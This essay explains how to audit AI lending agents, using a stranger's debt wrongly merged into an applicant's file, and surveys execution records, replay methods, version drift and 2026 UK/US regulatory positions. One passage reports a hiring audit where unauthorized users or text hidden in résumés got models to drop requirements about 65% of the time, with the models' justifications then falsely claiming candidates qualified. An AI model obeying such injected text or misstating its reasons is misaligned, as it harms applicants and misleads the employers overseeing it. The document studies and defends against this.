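Testing a model on altered applications works well when the lender knows which facts went into the decision. But an *AI agent*, a language-model system that uses tools and takes several steps to complete a task, gathers many of those facts itself. It can retrieve someone else's debts by mistake and apply the lender's formula to them correctly, in which case testing the formula would not reveal the error.

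### A debt that belonged to someone else

Suppose a lender gives an agent the loan formula and lets it handle applications from start to finish. An applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and is many years from retirement. Her score should be 8 − 1 − 0 = 7, above the threshold of 5. The table shows what the agent does instead.

| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads her application | Income 4, debt 1, R = 0 |
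| 2 | Searches a credit agency's files by name and date of birth | Two files, with debts of €10,000 and €30,000 |
| 3 | Summarises her finances | Total debt of €40,000 |
| 4 | Runs the loan formula | 8 − 4 − 0 = 4 |
| 5 | Refuses her and writes a letter | "Repay €10,000 and you will be approved" |

The second file belongs to a stranger with the same name and birthday. The advice is valid, because €10,000 less debt would raise the agent's score for her to 5. But the debt that kept her from getting the loan is the stranger's. She also owes €10,000, so the letter looks sensible, and she may spend a year paying off a debt that didn't affect the decision.

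When she reapplies, she will get the loan whether or not the agent repeats its mistake. She scores 8 − 3 = 5 with the stranger's debt included and 8 without it. She will probably think the advice was good, and the lender will count her as a success.

Other explanations of the model don't reveal the error either. A feature attribution would correctly show that debt took 4 points off her score. Examining the formula's internal workings would show that it subtracts debt as intended. A letter stating her total recorded debt would let her see that something was wrong, but not where the extra €30,000 came from. Finding the source requires the *execution record*, the stored log of the agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outputs. Steps 2 and 3 show the agent finding two files and adding them together. A regulator who saw this could check whether the agent had done the same to other people with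 common names.

### Why agents are harder to explain

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways agents differ from ordinary models. Agents act over many steps, so early errors carry forward. They also use outside tools, meet situations their designers didn't foresee, and do a lot between human checks. One of the failures the survey lists is a loan decision that nobody can audit.

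A tester can change each of the loan formula's three inputs. But an agent might read bank statements, emails and web pages, so a tester has no complete list of what to change. Many agents also keep a memory between tasks. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent recalling one user's health data while serving another. Two identical applications could get different decisions because of what the agent handled earlier.

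Another difficulty is that a language model can give different answers to the same case, because it usually picks each word partly at random. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) measured this variation using 32 invented cases about credit, trading, money laundering and investment portfolios. Claude Opus 5 gave its usual answer in 959 of 960 runs. In the remaining run, it changed a clear loan approval to a referral, with a defensible argument about a single missed payment. A much smaller model gave its usual answer 91% of the time when it worked alone and 79% when ten copies worked in a chain. Strong models can be very consistent, but an applicant who gets the odd result will also get a reasonable-sounding explanation for it.

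How a lender arranges its agents also affects the decisions. With randomness switched off, one copy of the small model and a chain of ten copies agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A lender that reorganises its agents may therefore change its lending policy without meaning to.

Many lenders rent their language models from outside providers, who replace them regularly. Han ran the same cases on four releases of Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. The second release reproduced all of the first one's usual decisions, but later releases reproduced only 29 of 32 (90.6%). Every changed decision was more cautious. The third and fourth releases departed from the first on different cases, so an auditor couldn't use a stable average to identify which past decisions to check. During this period the provider withdrew the setting that reduces randomness. Three changed cases are too few to estimate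 how often new releases change decisions. The newer decisions may be better, but a person contesting an old refusal needs to know what the old system did.

The problem can occur without a language model. Han retrained a simple credit model on more records and compared the two versions on 1,937 applicants. Their accuracy was almost identical, but 23 decisions changed. One applicant, case 2270, had an estimated risk of 55.80% under the old model and 54.88% under the new one. Because the lender refuses anyone at 55% or more, the refusal became a referral. An accurate explanation of the new model can't account for the old refusal. Han had kept the old model and could rerun it to recover the refusal and confirm that changing any one of three stated reasons would have led to a referral. A lender can keep old versions of its own credit model, but it usually can't keep those of a model it rents.

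### What an execution record has to contain

If nobody can rerun the agent, an auditor has to rely on what the lender stored at the time. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out five conditions that a record must meet. Applied to the wrong-debt case, they are:

- **Actions:** the record includes the search terms and both credit files, rather than only the fact that a search took place.
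- **Context:** it includes failed attempts, retries and approvals, such as an employee approving the refusal.
- **Rules:** it has enough detail for an auditor to determine whether the agent broke a rule.
- **Responsibility:** it connects the result to the people, agents and tools that produced it.
- **Integrity:** nobody can alter it without leaving a trace.

The condition about rules is easy to fail. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on information that no relevant entry contains, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied. Suppose the lender allows the agent to count a debt only if the tax number on the credit file matches the applicant's. If the log keeps names but not tax numbers, an auditor can't tell whether the agent broke this rule, however many other details the lender stored. Lenders therefore have to decide what to log before they know what will go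 wrong.

Records differ in how well they resist tampering. The weakest is an ordinary database that staff can edit. A better one lets them add entries but not delete or reorder them. In a stronger version, each entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an entry creates a mismatch with the code in the next one. With digital signatures, outsiders can check the record without trusting the lender's own system. But even a signed record shows only that nobody changed it after signing, so a summary that was false when the agent logged it would still pass the check.

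Checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in tests by Nian and colleagues, so the delay is a weak reason not to do it. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the record in the wrong-debt case contains a stranger's financial details. The lender can't simply send that record to the applicant, but a regulator could examine it.

To rerun a decision, a lender has to keep much more. Han lists the model, the exact results returned by each tool, the settings for randomness, the messages between agents and the thresholds in force. If a provider won't release its model, Han suggests using one that runs on the lender's own computers or giving the agent less authority.

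However, a successful rerun doesn't show a regulator that an agent made a sensible decision. Han gave the small model 32 real credit applications with randomness switched off. Its results were perfectly reproducible, with identical records every time, but it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the earlier credit model had refused.

Another approach is to let the language model read documents but not make the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that matches patients to clinical trials. A language model turns the trial's rules and the patient's records into logical conditions. It links each rule to its source text and marks each fact about the patient as observed, filled in by a stated policy, or unknown. A logic solver then makes the decision and finds the smallest set of conditions whose reversal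 would change it. Reversing these conditions always changes the decision within this formal version of the case.

The language model can still misread the records. A lender with such a system might correctly calculate that the applicant needs a recorded debt of €30,000, even though the debt belongs to a stranger. With this system, though, someone who doubted the figure could trace it to the stranger's file.

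### Replaying a run with one thing changed

An execution record shows what an agent did, but a regulator may also want to know what it would have done with the correct debt. Simply starting the agent again would mix the effect of the correction with the effect of chance. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, describe a way to hold chance fixed. The model picks each word, or piece of a word, by the rule

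choice = the option v with the largest value of log P(v) + U(v)

P(v) is the option's probability and U(v) is a random number. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, each option is chosen with probability P(v). In a replay, the computer reuses the old values of U and recalculates P from the changed input.

Suppose the agent makes the final decision itself instead of using the loan formula. The random numbers that day are 0.20 for approval and 0.90 for refusal.

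| Run | Probability of approval | Value for "approve" | Value for "refuse" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | −0.51 + 0.20 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.90 = −0.02 | Refuse |
| Replay with the correct debt | 90% | −0.11 + 0.20 = 0.09 | −2.30 + 0.90 = −1.40 | Approve |
| Replay with a different first name | 65% | −0.43 + 0.20 = −0.23 | −1.05 + 0.90 = −0.15 | Refuse |

The wrong debt, rather than her name, made the difference for this applicant. But changing the name still raised the chance of approval by 5 percentage points, which would affect many people if the agent handled thousands of applications. Replay is therefore useful for contesting a single decision but can't replace tests on many applicants.

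Most agents also act on the outside world, which may respond differently if the agent does something else. Farzaneh and colleagues use a simulator to predict the new response. They estimate the hidden conditions behind the original response with a neural network, then run the simulator under those conditions with the agent's new action. Causal recourse uses the same steps of abduction, action and prediction.

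They tested the method on an agent that configures a 5G mobile network. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicting data speeds was 0.15 for the replay, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run on the network and 0.33 for a fresh run on the simulator. The fresh runs did worse because they took place under new conditions. However, the "real" network was a detailed simulation and the replay used a simplified version of it, so the method used a better model of the environment than most lenders could get.

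Replay also requires the random numbers behind the original run, and Han notes that Claude's provider never gave customers control over them. But a lender might not need a simulator for the wrong-debt case. It could remove the stranger's file from the stored search results and replay the remaining steps, as long as the agent didn't start a new search.

Reusing the random numbers can give misleading answers when the same words mean different things. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent in a game that picks option 2, hiding from a bear. In another scene, option 2 means facing a lion. A word-by-word replay makes option 2 more likely in the new scene, although the original choice was the cautious one. The paper's method classifies the meaning of the original action and then favours actions with a corresponding meaning.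 It needs only samples of the model's answers, so it could work with a rented model. But the result depends on the categories. For example, refusing a loan and asking for another payslip might both count as cautious, even though the difference matters a great deal to the applicant.

### Explanations that miss the fault

Some developers attach a second language model to an agent to explain its actions as they happen. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), using a simulated agent that estimates electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. For ten consecutive hours, they added 600 megawatts to the demand readings. The agent's estimate drifted by as much as 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model wrote 30 explanations during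 this period, and none flagged a problem. One described the agent's action as a routine response to rising demand. As in the wrong-debt case, the explanation matched the agent's information, which was false.

The study doesn't show that such explainers miss faults in general. It tested only one size of error, about one and a half times the agent's normal error of 403 megawatts, and didn't check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. The prompt also told the models to focus on practical implications rather than the math, and two of the models were more than two years old. In another test, the researchers picked actions that went in the wrong direction when the agent's own planner had a better option. The models justified 80% to 95% of these, but the prompt had asked why the agent chose the action, which implies that it had a good reason. An explainer might do much better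 if it were told to look for faults, but a regulator should want that tested.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) examined faults in hiring systems' decisions as well as in their explanations. The audit tested four openly available models on 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs in India. When the models compared two candidates, all four favoured the one presented second. Two picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate came first. A candidate would not learn about this order effect from a recourse message about missing skills.

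The researchers also changed the names on the résumés and found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply, and one model gave the same weakened IT résumé 55 under one name and 78 under another. But the researchers picked out such examples afterwards, and some went in the opposite direction, so they are poor evidence of systematic bias.

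The audit then tested whether people without permission could change a decision. When such a user asked the models to drop a requirement and shortlist a candidate, the models complied about 65% of the time. Stating who had permission to do what, and marking the user's text as separate from the lender's or employer's rules, reduced the rate to about 1%.

The model's justification acquired a new fault in all 93 cases where an attempt of this kind, by a user or through text hidden in a résumé, reversed the decision, compared with 8 of the 2,098 cases where the decision stayed the same. For example, a model might start to claim that a candidate met a requirement when her résumé showed she didn't. Comparing stated reasons with the résumé could therefore be a good way to detect tampering, at least until attackers learn to make the two consistent. It wouldn't show whether the reasons reflect the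 model's internal computation, which Roy and colleagues didn't test.

One recommendation is that employers store the evidence, the assessment of each qualification, any authorised exception and the final decision separately. If an administrator waives the degree requirement, the record should show that the candidate has no degree and who waived the requirement. If the record stated only that the candidate qualified, an exception would look the same as an error.

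### What each kind of evidence can establish

The next table rates five kinds of evidence against five things a regulator may want to know about an agent. Bulk counterfactual tests run the agent on altered versions of many applications. Internal evidence comes from examining or changing parts of a network, as in activation patching. The ratings are judgements based on the research and assume the lender has done the work competently.

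| What the regulator wants to know | Recourse messages | Bulk counterfactual tests | Self-explanations | Internal evidence | Execution records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recourse exists | Some | Strong | Weak | None | Weak |
| A protected trait made no difference | None | Strong | Weak | Some | Some |
| The stated reason is true | Weak | Some | None | Some | Some |
| The decision can be reconstructed | None | Weak | None | Weak | Strong |
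| The agent will behave alike elsewhere | None | Some | Weak | Weak | Weak |

*Whether recourse exists.* A recourse message describes a change for one person, and it is evidence that recourse exists only if someone has run the agent with that change. Bulk tests can show what share of refused applicants have at least one realistic change that works, but an agent has too many possible inputs for a tester to prove that no change would work. Self-explanations can suggest changes to try, but language models' descriptions of their own thresholds are often wrong. Internal evidence describes the network, not what an applicant can change. Execution records show which facts and rules the agent used, which helps a tester decide what to vary, but they don't show what would have happened if those facts or rules had been different.

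Recourse messages leave out traits that people can't change, so they don't show a regulator whether a protected trait such as age made a difference. Bulk tests can change the trait directly, but the tester has to allow for chance. Suppose an agent refuses a borderline applicant 30% of the time whatever her age. If the tester runs her application once at each of two ages, the two decisions will differ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time even though age has no effect. The tester should run each version many times and compare the refusal rates. These tests can still miss a trait that the agent infers from other inputs.

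A self-explanation that mentions using a trait is a useful lead, but one that omits the trait is almost no evidence that the agent ignored it, since models have treated groups differently without saying so. Researchers have found representations of race and gender inside open models, though they can seldom examine a whole network. An execution record can show that the agent never received the applicant's age, but it can't rule out that the agent guessed her age from a pension payment on her bank statement.

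A stated reason is true only if the fact it cites is correct and the decision depended on that fact. In the wrong-debt case, the execution record shows that the fact was incorrect. A counterfactual test changes the fact and runs the agent again to check whether the decision depended on it, and internal evidence can sometimes check this too. None of these covers both conditions, but an execution record and a counterfactual test together make a strong check. A valid recourse message shows only that the decision depended on one input, which may be wrong. A self-explanation can't be used as evidence that it is true.

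A complete execution record lets an auditor reconstruct an agent's decision step by step, even if the provider has withdrawn the model. Bulk tests run on the current agent, which may no longer be the one that made the decision. Internal evidence helps only if someone kept a copy of the network that made the decision. A recourse message contains none of the steps, and a self-explanation may describe steps that never happened.

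No kind of evidence is a strong guide to whether an agent will behave the same way in other cases. Bulk tests can cover different names, wordings and orders of presentation, but their results apply only to cases like those tested, and only until the system changes. Self-explanations have helped observers predict models' answers to similar questions, though only modestly. Internal evidence should help, but circuits found on one task have often failed to carry over to another. Execution records can show that behaviour has drifted only after the fact, and a recourse message concerns a single applicant. Han therefore wants firms to reauthorise an agent whenever there is a material change to its model, its arrangement or the evidence they can keep. This is more demanding than an annual review, which could miss months of decisions by a replacement model.

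### What regulators published in 2026

British regulators addressed AI agents in 2026, mostly in general terms. In November, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises consumer lenders, set out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI system. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls it needs. The FCA plans to keep updating its web page *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). In October, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026)
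collected examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing programmes.

Under these expectations, the lender in the wrong-debt case couldn't blame the agent's supplier. Albu lists no explicit duty to keep an execution record, but it is hard to see how the lender could show that it controls the agent without such a record. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes a related concern in the FCA's Mills Review, which notes that AI models may answer similar questions differently, making it harder for firms to treat customers consistently and keep clear audit trails.

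Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. The wrong-debt case supports them. An employee who must approve each refusal but reads only the agent's summary sees an income of €40,000 and a debt of €40,000, and has no reason to object. The approval would be a safeguard only if the employee opened the two credit files.

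The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the report says that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, but that responsibilities may be hard to sort out when several suppliers are involved. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, adds that organisations may need a separate system to monitor agents' logs, interpret them and step in when necessary. Such a system could catch a pattern such as merged credit files, but if it is another language model, the grid study is a reason to test it with planted errors first.

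The report has limited force because it expressly isn't guidance or a statement of formal expectations, as the legal blog Inside Privacy points out. The ICO planned to update its guidance on automated decisions separately, starting with public consultations in 2026. The law firm Knights describes draft guidance that would make organisations responsible for automated decisions by third-party systems. It would also require them to monitor for bias and errors and give people a way to challenge decisions. For the wrong-debt applicant, monitoring may matter more than the right to challenge, because her letter gives her no reason to suspect an error.

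In 2026, US banking regulators issued SR 26-2, which revised their guidance on managing model risk. Han notes that it excludes generative and agentic AI. Regulation B still requires lenders that use agents to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. In the wrong-debt case, a lender could truthfully list the applicant's debt as a factor it had scored, and the notice would not show that the debt belonged to someone else.
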